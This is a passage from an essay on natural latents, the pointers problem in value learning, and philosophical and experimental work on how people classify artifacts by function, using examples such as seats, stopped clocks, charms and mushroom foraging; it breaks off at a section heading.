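Wentworth and Lorell imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some data but may explain the data differently. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice treats a list of numbers as rolls of a loaded die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a complicated neural network. Both explanations contain *latent variables*, which are quantities the observer doesn't see but uses to explain the data. The bias of the die is a latent variable in Alice's explanation.

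Now split the data into parts, such as the first hundred rolls and the next hundred. A latent variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: for someone who knows the latent, one part of the data contains no further information about the other.
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out the latent.

The die's bias approximately meets both conditions. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second hundred rolls from the first hundred, and either set of rolls gives a reasonable estimate of the bias. The temperature of a gas is another example, because every sizable region of the gas has the same temperature, and the detailed states of distant regions are otherwise unrelated.

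The main theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent meets the mediation condition, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. Bob's latent must contain any information the two parts share, since otherwise one part would still help him predict the other after he knew his latent. By redundancy, both parts contain Alice's latent, so Bob's latent must contain it too. Whatever connects the two sets of a hundred rolls in Bob's network must therefore encode the die's bias, perhaps along with other things. If Bob's latent is also natural, the two latents determine each other.

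No other kind of latent has this guarantee. Bob can use the first hundred rolls themselves as a latent, because someone who already knows them can't learn anything more from them. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to follow from Bob's only if it can be worked out from the first hundred rolls alone. The same argument applies to the second hundred, so Alice's latent must meet the redundancy condition.

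The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If Bob's latent mediates perfectly, and each part of the data alone leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about it.

### Seats as a natural latent

Suppose half the objects in a park are seat-like. Visitors sit on a seat-like object with probability 0.9 and on any other object with probability 0.05, and they don't influence one another. Each visitor is then 0.9/0.05 = 18 times as likely to sit on an object if it is seat-like. If five visitors all sit on the same object, the odds that it is seat-like are 18⁵ to one, or about 1.9 million to one. Even for an observer who had expected only one object in a thousand to be seat-like, the odds would be about 1,900 to one.

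To apply the theorem, let the first part of the data be what five visitors do with each object on Monday, and the second part what five others do on Tuesday. Being seat-like mediates between the two days, because nothing else connects them. It is also nearly redundant, meaning that either day's data is almost enough to determine it. An observer who calls an object a seat when at least three of the day's five visitors sit on it will mislabel fewer than 1% of objects. Either day's data leaves an average of about 0.02 bits of uncertainty about whether an object is seat-like. So if another observer, even an alien zoologist with no interest in sitting, predicts the same behavior and fully explains the connection between the two days, their explanation can leave at most about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about this.

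The example groups visitors because a single visitor would be a much weaker source. Wentworth and Lorell also recommend grouping the die rolls, because treating a thousand rolls as two blocks of five hundred gives a better guarantee than treating them as a thousand separate parts.

Neither the theorem nor this example includes a planner or reward function. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.05 describe what visitors do, and every compatible planner-reward pair gives the same behavior. More data therefore reduces the uncertainty about which objects are seats, but not the uncertainty about goals. The intended account of a visitor and its double negation give every action the same probability, so new observations don't change the odds between them.

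### The same information under opposite labels

Since natural latents translate between observers, we might hope they also translate goals. Suppose some regular visitors sit on most benches and the rest hardly ever sit. Alice explains the difference by saying the first group likes sitting. Bob thinks people do the opposite of what would please them, so he says the first group dislikes it.

Both explanations contain a natural latent. Each latent accounts for the connection between a visitor's choices on Monday and Tuesday, and an observer can work out its value from enough choices on either day. The theorem applies, so Alice and Bob can translate perfectly. But Alice's "likes sitting" translates to Bob's "dislikes sitting". Although they have the same information about every visitor, Alice would offer the first group a chair and Bob would take it away.

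Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss this case, but it follows from what they prove. Their theorem guarantees that two latents contain the same information, not that both observers take it to mean the same thing. That difference in meaning matters a great deal for goals but not for the extension of "seat", since Bob picks out the same objects as Alice even if he calls the category "type 7".

### When everybody makes the same mistake

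Suppose we now remove the problem of opposite labels by assuming that visitors want to sit on whatever is good for them to sit on. They sit with probability 0.9 if an object looks good to them and 0.05 if it doesn't. Good objects always look good, but bad objects sometimes do too. If five visitors in a row sit on a bench, how confident can we be that it is good to sit on?

How strongly several sitters favor "good" depends on whether visitors make their mistakes independently. If each visitor independently has a one-in-ten chance of being fooled by a bad object, and sits on it with probability 0.9 when fooled and 0.05 otherwise, then the chance that a visitor sits on a bad object is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. The chance for a good object is 0.9, so five sitters favor "good" by (0.9/0.135)⁵, or about 13,000 to one.

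Suppose instead that one bad object in ten has a hidden crack that fools everybody. After five people have sat on the bench, we can be nearly certain that it looks good, but a sixth sitter tells us little more because they see the same surface as the other five. The odds that the bench is good stay at ten to one, however many more people sit on it. Those odds depend on our assumption about how many bad objects are deceptive, which the visitors' behavior can't confirm.

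The table starts from even odds in each case:

| What the observer wants to know | After 5 sitters | After 10 sitters |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the object is seat-like | 1.9 million to 1 | 3.6 trillion to 1 |
| Whether it is good to sit on, if visitors err separately | 13,000 to 1 | 170 million to 1 |
| Whether it is good to sit on, if they err together | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Whether the intended account is right, rather than its double negation | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

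When visitors make the same mistake, the natural latent is how the object looks to them. "Good to sit on" fails both conditions, because knowing that a bench is bad doesn't explain why ten people in a row sat on it, and their sitting doesn't reveal that it is bad. A learner that looks for natural latents in this behavior will therefore converge on the use criterion and become increasingly confident in it.

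Other data can reveal other latent variables. If a bench tips over under different visitors on different days, a learner can infer that it is unstable. But instability is a physical property, and to get from it to a functional concept, the learner still has to assume that people would rather not fall off.

### How closely the observers must agree

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the data, which compatible pairs do by definition. A machine that is still learning about people has to achieve this agreement, and will probably do so only approximately.

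Approximate agreement between two agents' predictions may not be enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a communication channel that takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, but allows a chance of about 1 in 2⁵⁰ that the two are unrelated. Bob has these probabilities reversed. By a standard measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, which is very little for a system of this size. But Alice's natural latent contains the whole million-bit message, while Bob's contains nothing.

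Alice and Bob expect completely different outputs, so it seems odd to say they nearly agree. The essay accepts that the measure may be at fault. It also gives a particular way of constructing natural latents that bounds the mismatch, though it calls the bound mediocre.

The example may be less worrying for concepts like "seat", because new data would soon show whether Alice or Bob was right. Fifty bits is not much evidence, since each sitter in the park supplies about 4.2 bits in favor of "seat" and a dozen sitters supply 50. The theorem is most reassuring about things that people and the learner have both observed many times, and least reassuring about rare objects on which their predictions may still differ.

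### Whether rough pointing is enough

The theorem doesn't prove Wentworth's claim that minds choose among a limited number of natural concepts. Wentworth restates this claim in a reply to the essay *Abstractions are not Natural*, saying that the natural abstractions in any environment form a *discrete* set.

A rough indication of what people mean would then be enough to pick out the concept. If there are a thousand candidates and each example rules out half of those remaining, about ten examples will leave only one. But infinitely many candidates would still fit after any number of examples if they formed a continuous range.

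The discreteness of functional concepts depends partly on how people behave. In the park, people sit on objects at one of two rates, so a learner that sets its threshold at 20% picks out the same seats as one that sets it at 80%. If the rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, each threshold would give a different set of seats, and the behavior would provide no reason to choose one over another.

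Real furniture is probably closer to the first case. People's legs are similar in length, and carpenters make chairs to fit them, so many objects are very easy to sit on. Steps, low walls and sturdy tables fall in between, but people might hesitate to call them seats, so a learner can be unsure about them too.

Two distinct concepts can cause more trouble if they apply to nearly the same things. Suppose one seat in a hundred has a hidden crack and the rest are good to sit on. "Things people sit on" and "things that are good to sit on" then agree about 99% of seats, and pointing at a bench, a stump and a sofa won't show a learner which one is meant. Rough pointing can therefore lead the learner to the wrong concept. This doesn't refute Wentworth, since the two concepts differ in kind and there need not be a continuous range between them. People can correct a learner's concept of a chair by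 saying whether a cracked chair is still a chair, but they can't as easily correct its concept of "good to sit on" if they don't know about the crack either.

The park example also simplifies the theory by treating "seat" as a single latent. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* suggests that most everyday words, such as "car" and "rolling", correspond to more complicated structures made from several natural latents. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth says that natural latents identify which information matters far away, but reveal much less about how to represent it or what laws connect the variables. The claim that ordinary functional concepts are natural in this sense is therefore still a conjecture.

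### Whose senses and whose goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two minds arrive at the same concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike. Suppose two machines have the same goals and explore the same places, but one has a color camera and the other has a black-and-white camera. Only the first is likely to form a concept of blue.

Wentworth replies that minds with different senses can still converge on the same concepts if they are capable enough. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they developed concepts of both once they could build instruments to detect them. A commenter adds the example of Tadoma, a method deafblind people use to follow speech by touch. The senses affect how hard it is to form a concept, but a sufficiently capable mind can often find another way to form it.

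The observer seems not to matter in Wentworth's example of the box of bouncing balls, which *The Plan − 2025 Update* presents as a gas. The few quantities that persist through the chaos are the same for a person, an alien or a superintelligent machine. These quantities are little help to an observer who cares only about where one particular molecule will end up, but nothing else the observer could measure in practice would help more.

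Observers with the same senses can develop different concepts if their goals differ. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes a game on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white. A player moves a cursor around the grid and can change the color of the square it is on. The first player scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. The second scores for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle. If both see the same grid and have to keep their programs short, the first will probably develop the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "edge" and "middle".

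Wentworth accepts that narrow goals can have this effect. The hypothesis is about minds whose goals require fairly general abilities, because such minds may at some point need almost any of the natural abstractions around them. Wentworth says it would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if such minds had different goals and failed to converge on the same abstractions.

Another commenter suggests putting both players on the same grid. The players want opposite colors on 18 of the 36 squares, so each will keep undoing the other's work. The second player's goals are then part of the first player's environment, and the first player needs the categories "edge" and "middle" to predict which squares will change back, even though they are useless for its own score.

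Functional concepts fit this second version of the game. People's purposes are part of the world that the learner is trying to predict, so it has a reason to learn categories that reflect those purposes even if it doesn't share them. For example, if one gardener pulls up clover and another sows it, a description of clover alone isn't enough to tell whether it is a weed. But a learner that watches each gardener can predict what they will do with the next patch. It learns a relation between plants and gardeners. By the use criterion, this may be all there is to know about weeds. Whether either gardener would be better off leaving the clover alone is a separate question.

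Goals may also matter because memory is limited. A reader of Wentworth's 2021 post pointed out that the best lossless compression of a file doesn't depend on what the user wants, but the best lossy compression, which discards information, does. Someone who can store only one fact about each piece of furniture might record whether people can sit on it, while a furniture mover with the same limit might record whether one person can lift it. Wentworth answered that people can use a concept without holding all the information it summarizes. They knew that trees of one species had something in common long before anyone could read the species' DNA. This explains how a mind can refer to a summary too large for it to store, but not why two minds with limited memory would keep the same small summary. A learner with more memory can store both facts about the furniture and learn from people's speech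 which one "seat" refers to.

The hypothesis may also become trivial if it applies only to minds with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals. *Abstractions are not Natural* warns that with enough such conditions, it would mean only that identical minds have identical concepts. This is a serious problem for the claim that any intelligent mind would arrive at human concepts on its own. It is less serious for a learner that has plenty of data about people and is trying to predict them, because that learner doesn't need to arrive at the concept of a seat on its own.

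A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* thinks that even such a learner might struggle with concepts like love and humor, which may depend on how human minds work internally. "Seat" is probably easier, since people's behavior shows most of what matters about it, and "comfortable" may fall somewhere in between.

### The pointers problem

Learning what people value requires knowing what their values are about. According to *The Pointers Problem*, people care about things like trees, cars and other people, and very little about the patterns of light that reach their eyes or the positions of molecules. These things are latent variables in people's models of the world. A machine meant to serve human values has to find out what, if anything, these variables correspond to in reality or in its own model. The essay calls this the *pointers problem*.

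People also want the things they value to be real. For example, they want others to be happy, not just look happy. Suppose a machine shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. One world has a massacre in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as the others. If they rank a world lower only when its news reports show mass graves, the machine may conclude that they don't mind massacres as long as the news doesn't cover them.

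The essay points out that behavior leaves values uncertain even if the person reasons and plans perfectly. People act on their estimates of the world, so their choices don't show how they value the difference between an estimate and the truth. Their choices also don't show how much they value the happiness of strangers they can't affect. Giving them a chance to help a stranger could partly solve the second problem, but not the first.

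Natural latents may help a machine identify what some human concepts refer to. A tree is a pattern that occurs in many places, and studying one tree provides information about others, so a machine that predicts the world well should have something equivalent to the human concept. But some human concepts correspond to nothing real. If somebody wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, no translation of the concept will determine what a machine should do. One commenter suggests that the answer should depend on how people would want to handle such discoveries, since they have often had to revise their beliefs about things they valued. This seems reasonable, but it means the machine must learn more about what people want before it can finish working out what their values refer to.

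### An apparent circle

The pointers problem seems to make learning circular for concepts that depend on goals. To learn what Ruth values, a machine needs the concepts in which she values things. If one of those concepts is "treat", the machine can't tell which foods are treats until it knows what she values.

Such a circle can still have a single solution. If x = 10 − y and x = 4y, each number depends on the other, but the only solution is x = 8 and y = 2. If the second equation is instead y = 10 − x, it repeats the first, and there are infinitely many solutions.

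Ruth's case is like the second pair of equations. Her behavior fits two accounts. In one, biscuits are treats and she takes them because she wants them. In the other, biscuits aren't treats and she takes them because she can't resist food in plain sight. "Treats are foods she wants" and "she wants treats" are true in both. Requiring her goals and her concepts to be consistent with each other doesn't rule out either account, because the goals and concepts can change together.

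The machine can avoid the circle by starting with concepts that don't depend on goals. It can learn what biscuits are from their ingredients and appearance, and what seats are from where people sit. It can then use these concepts to state hypotheses about what Ruth wants, such as that she wants biscuits or that she wants to lose weight. It needs a normative assumption to choose between them, and it can't tell which foods are treats until it has chosen. If the assumption is wrong, the machine will be wrong about treats too, but it will still know which things are biscuits or seats.

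## Broken, misused and ineffective things

People apply functional concepts to things that have stopped working, and even to things that never worked. For example, a machine that has learned what seats are from where people sit will encounter chairs that nobody can sit on. The use, goal and design criteria often conflict for such things, and the right answer can depend on whether people are making a mistake.

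### A stopped clock

The clock in a railway station stopped months ago, and passengers have learned to ignore it. It isn't a clock by the use criterion, because nobody tells the time by it. It isn't one by the goal criterion either, because anyone who relied on it would miss their train. Only the design criterion gives the ordinary answer, that it is a broken clock.

*Two conceptions of technical malfunction* distinguishes two readings of "malfunctioning". The word may work like "red", so that a malfunctioning clock is still a clock, or like "fake", so that it isn't. Examining the object's gears won't show which reading is right, because both sides agree that it can't do what clocks do. Toyoshima and Jansen, in *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, suggest that the answer depends at least partly on how we define the particular kind of object. For example, a smartphone that can no longer make calls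 might still be a smartphone.

Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, gives a reason to side with ordinary usage. Calling something broken means that it can't do something it should be able to do, so it must still have a function. The philosopher Christopher Boorse holds that a broken artifact has no function until somebody repairs it. Eaton asks what "repair" could mean on this view, if not restoring the thing's ability to perform its function.

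Applied to kinds of objects, the use criterion would count the station clock as a clock, because it belongs to a kind that people use to tell the time. But counting uses can still give the wrong function. Eaton cites a survey in which three in ten paper clips got lost and only one in ten ever held papers together. Most fire extinguishers never put out a fire. An observer who knew people's whole policy would know that they would use the extinguisher in a fire, but would also know every odd job they would do with a paper clip.

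Recognizing a clock is easier than recognizing a malfunction. In a paper in the collection *Artefacts in Analytic Metaphysics* (Houkes and Vermaas, 2009), Lynne Rudder Baker says that a thing malfunctions if it fails to perform its intended function when a competent person tries to use it for that function in the conditions it was designed for. The function must also be physically possible. So a car with an empty tank is not malfunctioning, and neither is a computer that a two-year-old can't operate.

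This definition requires an observer to distinguish a user's mistakes from his goals. Suppose a man presses a button on a drinks machine, gets hot water and drinks it. He may have wanted coffee but the machine failed, he may have wanted coffee but pressed the wrong button, or he may have wanted hot water. Baker's definition counts only the first case as a malfunction, so the observer has to judge what the man wanted and how competent he was.

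Toyoshima and Jansen describe an alternative that leaves out the operator. An object has a malfunction if it has a function but wouldn't perform it in the relevant situation. A car whose ignition plug is soaked in fuel has a malfunction even while it stands unused in a garage. A mechanic can test for this without knowing anything about the driver, but must already know what the car is for.

### A chair used as a ladder

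Ruth climbs on a kitchen chair to change a light bulb. If a ladder is whatever people climb to reach things, the chair is a ladder by the use criterion. It is a ladder by the goal criterion if climbing it is better for her than leaving the bulb alone, which depends on how much she minds the dark and how likely she is to fall. It is only a chair by the design criterion. Most people would agree with the design criterion and say that she is using a chair *as* a ladder.

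People constantly use things for purposes other than their intended ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Beth Preston distinguishes an artifact's *proper function*, what it is supposed to do, from its *system functions*, whatever it does as part of some arrangement. A plate's proper function is to hold food, but a plate can also catch water under a potted plant or press moisture out of tofu. Eaton adds that a fork remains a fork even if its owner uses it only to scrape burnt food off pans.

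A learner has to distinguish standard uses from improvised ones, but it doesn't have to decide whether Ruth is making a mistake. Her behavior helps somewhat, because she would take a ladder if there were one next to the chair. That is a fact about her policy, so it is the same under every compatible pair. This method fails for the owner of the fork, who may prefer the fork to any scrubber on sale. The learner has to look at what other people do with forks, or at how forks came to exist, to find out that it is a fork.

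Even if we knew everybody's reward function, the goal criterion would still count lucky benefits along with real functions. Eaton repeats an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which a steel belt buckle happens to stop a bullet. The buckle served its owner extremely well, but that doesn't make it armor.

### A charm that does nothing

People in many countries wear a nazar, an eye-shaped amulet meant to protect them from the evil eye. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga uses it as an example of what Preston calls a *phantom function*, a function that no object of the kind has ever been able to perform. Another example is the beaked mask that doctors wore against the plague, which was useless because it relied on a false theory of how the disease spread.

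A chair takes the weight off the legs of anyone who sits on it, whatever they want and however badly they plan, so a learner can describe its use by its effect. A nazar, a blue glass amulet, has no protective effect to observe, so the learner only sees somebody wearing it. Saying that the wearer uses it for protection attributes to them both an aim and the mistaken belief that the glass will help. But the wearer might just like how it looks, which would explain the same behavior without any mistake.

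The other criteria have the same difficulty. By the goal criterion, the nazar isn't a charm if its wearer wants only protection, but it may be one if the wearer also values feeling safe. The design criterion works if the maker believed in the evil eye, but a skeptical factory owner may have intended only to sell glass to people who believed in it.

A learner could define charms as things that people *say* protect them. This would pick out roughly the right objects, and every compatible pair agrees about what people say. But it wouldn't establish that the wearers believe the charms protect them, or that they want protection.

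Useless remedies are a little easier to identify, because people's behavior connects them to illness. Suppose people drink a certain herbal tea when they have a cold and stop when they recover. A learner can classify the tea as something people take when they have a cold, without knowing what they want from it. A clinical trial can then show that the tea doesn't shorten colds, but not whether the drinkers hoped for a cure or just wanted a warm drink. A learner that assumes people usually choose what serves them will favor the second explanation, and will find it hard to discover that any popular remedy fails to do what people take it for.

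### Three theories of function

Philosophers have mainly explained an artifact's function by its maker's intentions, its current uses and capacities, or the history of things like it. A learner would have to observe something different under each theory.

| Theory | What to observe | Stopped clock | Chair under a light bulb | Nazar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's intention | What makers plan, say and do | For telling the time | For sitting on | For protection, if the maker meant it to be |
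| Current use or capacity | What people do with the object, and what it can do | Not for telling the time | For sitting on and for climbing | Not for protection |
| History of reproduction | Which earlier objects people copied, and why | For telling the time | For sitting on | Disputed |

On the first theory, a designer gives an object a function by making it for some purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Neander thinks it is enough that the designer believes or hopes the object will have the desired effect. This easily explains how a thing can be broken and how a new invention can have a function before it works.

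The theory gives makers more authority than they seem to have. Thomas Edison expected people to use the phonograph mainly for dictation and similar jobs, and Eaton reports that playing music was almost an afterthought. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, supposes that Alexander Graham Bell meant the telephone to help people with poor hearing. If the maker's intention determined what a thing is, every telephone would then be a hearing aid. Koslicki thinks users can sometimes overrule makers, but that users' attitudes can also be a poor guide to what a thing is.

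The second theory bases an object's function on what the object does. In Robert Cummins's version, a thing's function is its contribution to some ability of a larger system, as the heart's pumping contributes to circulation. But a chair can contribute to many systems, including a meal, a barricade and a bonfire. *Is art an adaptation?* points out that such functions are relative to the system we are interested in. A learner can therefore list everything a chair does without knowing any goals, but it needs to know which systems matter to people to identify one of these as the chair's function.

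The third theory is modeled on biology. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only pumping helped earlier animals survive and pass on their hearts. Ruth Millikan therefore holds that a thing's proper function is what earlier things of its kind did that led to their reproduction. The station clock is for telling the time because people copied earlier clocks that told the time. That history stays the same when one clock fails, so the clock keeps its function. For the same reason, a fork isn't for scrubbing pans just because one owner uses it that way.

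### Whether history replaces knowledge of goals

The historical theory may not let a learner avoid asking what people want, because people don't copy artifacts at random. Eaton says that an artifact is successful, and so gets copied, when some members of a society consider what it does valuable. If this is part of the definition, a learner has to find out what earlier people valued, and their behavior fits as many reward functions as anybody else's.

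A purely causal definition would avoid this. Suppose a town's clockmakers sell accurate and inaccurate clocks in identical cases, and buyers choose the accurate ones. Perhaps the buyers want to be on time and choose well, or perhaps they want to be late and always choose the wrong clock. Either way, the makers keep copying the accurate clocks because those sell. A learner can therefore conclude that clocks exist because they tell the time, without deciding whether anybody wanted to know it.

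For clocks, history can replace knowledge of goals, as long as "because" refers only to what the copying depended on. The evidence may still be hard to find. Eaton describes how breeders gave basset hounds long ears to trap scent while hunting, and now preserve them because people find them cute. Skeletons and pedigrees might not reveal this change. It would help to know whether breeders would still keep a long-eared dog that couldn't follow a trail. The difficulty is a shortage of data about what breeders would do, so more data could remedy it.

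Some defenders of the historical theory also deny that purposes come first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Preston argues that the intention to make plates is passed on in cultures that have plates. Crawford Elder similarly holds that a long history of copying shapes what an artisan does. This may explain well where purposes come from, but a learner can know that a purpose has been handed down without knowing what it is.

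Charms are harder for the historical theory to explain, because no nazar has ever protected its wearer from the evil eye, so none can have been copied for doing so. *Phantom Functions and the Evolutionary Theory of Artefact Proper Function* argues that the theory can account for such phantom functions. Preston proposed a criterion that allows them to be proper functions, but *The Problem of Phantom Functions* objects that this criterion can't explain why an object is *supposed* to do anything.

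A causal version of the theory could assign the nazar a function it does perform, such as reassuring people. To assign it the function of protection, the theory would have to assume that people copied it because they *believed* it protected them. A learner would then have to work out what earlier people believed and wanted, so for charms, appealing to history does not remove the problem.

Inventions are hard for a different reason, since the first object of a new kind has no predecessors. Millikan holds that it gets its function from its maker's intention. Artiga instead combines history and intention. In his paradigm case of function, people have reproduced a kind of thing partly because of some effect, and somebody with control over a particular object of that kind intends it to have that effect. On either view, knowing what a new invention is for requires knowing something about its maker's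 aims.

### Whether function decides membership at all

So far we have assumed that a thing's function determines which concept it falls under. Juvshik argues against this assumption in *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, rejecting the view that every artifact has a function and that for every kind of artifact there is some function that all its members have and nothing else does.

Doodles are a counterexample to the first part, since people make them intentionally but not for any purpose. The second part fails because different kinds can share a function. Chairs and stools both seat one person, and adding "with back support" doesn't separate them, because some chairs lack backs and some stools have them. We could invent narrower functions for narrower kinds, such as a particular 1957 desk chair, but then "chair" would no longer name a kind.

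Members of a kind can also lack its usual function. Someone may build a chair purely for show, intending that nobody ever sit on it. The philosopher Simon Evnine, replying to similar cases, argues that the chair is still for sitting on because it is a chair, and that its maker's purpose merely conflicts with that function. Juvshik thinks that if someone sat on it, the maker could fairly object that it isn't for sitting on.

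If Juvshik is right that function doesn't decide what counts as a chair, a learner can be unsure what chairs are for without being unsure which things are chairs. It can also identify chairs by their shape, their structure and how people make them.

Juvshik prefers to define artifacts by their makers' intentions, which seems to bring back the problem of inferring goals. But the intention may be easier to find than the goal behind it. In one of Juvshik's examples, somebody builds a chair in the garage to calm down after a fight with their boyfriend. Their goal is to calm down, but the chair is still for sitting on.

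If we watched this person level the legs and test the seat, we could tell that they were making something fit to sit on, even if we didn't know whether they wanted a chair, some money or a distraction. The maker of a show chair might do exactly the same, so we couldn't be sure that the result was for sitting on, but we could still call it a chair.

### When to throw away a mushroom

Other concepts depend on how much people want things. Suppose a forager has to decide whether to eat each mushroom or discard it. Discarding a mushroom costs 1, because the forager loses a meal. Eating it costs L if it is poisonous and nothing otherwise. If the risk of poison is p, the average cost of eating it is pL, so discarding it is worthwhile when

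pL > 1, or p > 1/L.

For one forager, poisoning is 100 times as bad as discarding a mushroom, so discarding is worthwhile above a risk of 1%. For a second, poisoning is only 10 times as bad, because the worst that can happen is an upset stomach, so the threshold is 10%. But if the second forager overestimates every risk tenfold, treating 1% as 10% and anything above 10% as certain, they will also discard every mushroom with a risk above 1%. So will a third forager, for whom poisoning is 1,000 times as bad but who sees only a tenth of each risk.

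| Cost of poisoning | How the forager sees the risk | Discards above | Should discard above | Is a 5% risk worth discarding? | Is a 0.5% risk worth discarding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A tenth of its true size | 1% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | Accurately | 1% | 1% | Yes | No |
| 10 | Ten times its true size | 1% | 10% | No | No |

All three foragers keep and discard the same mushrooms, so "mushrooms the forager discards" has the same extension in every row, but the extension of "mushrooms worth discarding" varies. If poisoning counts as a harm of 100, a mushroom with a 5% risk has an average harm of 5, which is more than the meal is worth. If poisoning counts as 10, the average harm is only 0.5, and the forager is discarding a mushroom worth eating.

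In all three accounts in the table, the forager likes mushrooms, dislikes poison and tries to choose sensibly. The accounts share all the obvious coarse information about goals, but that information doesn't determine which mushrooms are worth discarding. Excluding planners that ignore or reverse what people want wouldn't rule out any of the three.

We could try to tell the foragers apart by asking them about the risk or offering them bets. The one who overstates risks would call a 5% risk 50%, and might bet accordingly. But as with Ruth's answers about biscuits, the forager's answers and bets are good evidence only if we assume the forager answers honestly and bets to win.

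A weaker assumption would settle some cases. If we knew the forager misjudges risks by at most a factor of ten, then any mushroom with a risk above 10% would be worth discarding, and any below 0.1% would be worth keeping. Only the mushrooms in between would remain uncertain. For a concept with a threshold, coarse information about people's errors may be enough to settle the clear cases, but it has to include a limit on how large those errors can be.

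### Which concepts inherit the ambiguity

We can test whether a concept inherits the ambiguity about goals by redescribing an apparent mistake as a preference, keeping everyone's behavior the same, and checking whether any object changes category. If passengers ignored the station clock because they liked missing trains, it would still be a clock. Mushrooms would be just as poisonous if foragers discarded them because they enjoyed throwing them. Concepts like these depend on physical facts, on what people do, or on what caused earlier objects to be copied.

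"Worth discarding", "treat", "waste of money" and "good to sit on" all fail this check because they concern what would serve people. "Charm" also fails if it means something people wear in order to be safe, even though a charm doesn't have to serve them. A charm has no effect that could reveal its purpose, so the purpose exists only in what people believe and want.

Many ordinary words can be understood in more than one way. The ambiguity of inferring goals from behavior extends to "weed" if the word means a plant that gardeners would be better off without, but not if it means a plant that they pull up.

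## Experiments on how people classify artifacts and learn their functions

Whether a word like "weed" inherits the ambiguity about goals depends on how people use it, which experiments can test. Psychologists have mostly studied words for artifacts, typically by describing an odd object and asking people what it is or what it is for. A learner can observe an object's shape and use but not its maker's intention, so it matters which of these people's answers depend on.

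### Rubber sweaters and floating prisons

In *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?* (1989), Malt and Johnson tested whether having the right function is necessary or sufficient for an artifact to belong to a category. To get the functions, they asked 20 people to write down what each of 17 common artifacts is for, in enough detail to tell it apart from similar things. Another 24 people then named the artifacts from these descriptions. The researchers dropped five artifacts because people couldn't reliably recognize them from a description of their appearance.

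Malt and Johnson tested whether the right function is enough to place an object in a category by keeping each artifact's function and changing everything else. Their altered sweater was a rubber garment with buckles across the back and sleeves that ended in gloves, but people still wore it over a shirt for warmth. Forty people rated whether each object belonged to its category, from 1 ("definitely is not") to 7 ("definitely is"), with 4 meaning "can't decide". Ordinary versions of the 12 artifacts averaged 6.58 and altered versions averaged 4.35. Seven altered objects scored above the midpoint, but the right function was not enough for the other five, which scored below it.

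Another experiment tested whether function is necessary by keeping each object's appearance and changing its function. The ordinary boat was wedge-shaped, with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides, and it carried people over water for work or recreation. Other versions looked the same, but one was an offshore prison, one sheltered marine animals on the way back to their habitat, and one collected samples of sea life and never allowed anyone on board. Fifty-six people rated these objects. The average ratings fell from 6.54 for the ordinary versions to 5.17, 4.67 and 4.14 as the functions became less like the usual one. Even when the description said the object couldn't serve its usual function, seven of the 12 objects scored above the midpoint.

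An average rating of 4.14 is barely above "can't decide", so function clearly mattered to people. Losing the usual function lowered the ratings by about as much as losing the usual appearance did. Appearance more clearly outweighed function in Malt and Johnson's 1992 experiments. People accepted objects with a normal appearance and an unusual function 58% of the time, but objects with an unusual appearance and a normal function only 25% of the time.

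One could object that the functions were too narrow. If boats are for keeping things above water, the floating prison has the right function. Malt and Johnson reply that such a broad function would also cover rafts and life preservers, just as "for people to sit on" would make chairs and stools count as couches. Broader categories, such as vehicles, are even harder to define by function. Most vehicles get people from one place to another without much effort, but so do escalators.

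A learner can see an object's appearance without knowing anyone's aims, so these results suggest that the learner's task is easier. They don't show whether use or design matters more, because the descriptions didn't separate the two. People learned that the sweater "is used" for warmth but that the boat "is made" to carry passengers.

### The best evidence for the maker's intention

According to Kelemen and Carey (2007), in *The Essence of Artifacts*, adults take a *design stance* toward artifacts. They assume that somebody made an artifact to serve a function, and that this intention explains its form, the uses it allows and what kind of thing it is. A coffee mug can hold pencils, but it exists because somebody wanted something to drink coffee from. Bloom holds a similar view.

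The best evidence comes from experiments in which the maker's intention conflicts with the object's form or use. Kelemen and Carey describe several. People judged that an object with the features of an umbrella was a lampshade if its maker had meant it to be one. They said that an object made for exercising backs was for that purpose, even though people used it every day to stretch clothes. They called something a teapot if its maker had intended it for making tea, even though its owner watered flowers with it. In a simpler example from German, Truxaw and Defeyter (2007), a pen is still a pen, and still for writing, while somebody stirs a drink with it.

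The clothes stretcher is the hardest of these for the use criterion, because everything people now do with it suggests the wrong answer. A learner would have to find out what the maker intended, perhaps by watching the maker test the object on people's backs.

Kelemen and Carey also reply to Malt and Johnson, whose later experiments included a rubber sphere that a team of dolphins pulled through the water. Its stated purpose was to carry people, as a boat does, but participants denied that it was a boat. Kelemen and Carey suggest that participants simply didn't believe anyone would design a boat that way. On this view, appearance matters because it is evidence of the maker's intention. People try to make sense of everything they know about an object, inferring its function from its form and what its maker intended from what it could do.

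This is plausible, since someone who wanted to cross a lake would not use dolphins. But it makes the theory hard to test, because either result can be made to fit. If people classify an object by its stated intention, that supports the theory, and if they classify it by appearance, they can be said to have inferred a different intention from the appearance. A fairer test would use objects that someone might really have made.

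### When a community changes an object's use

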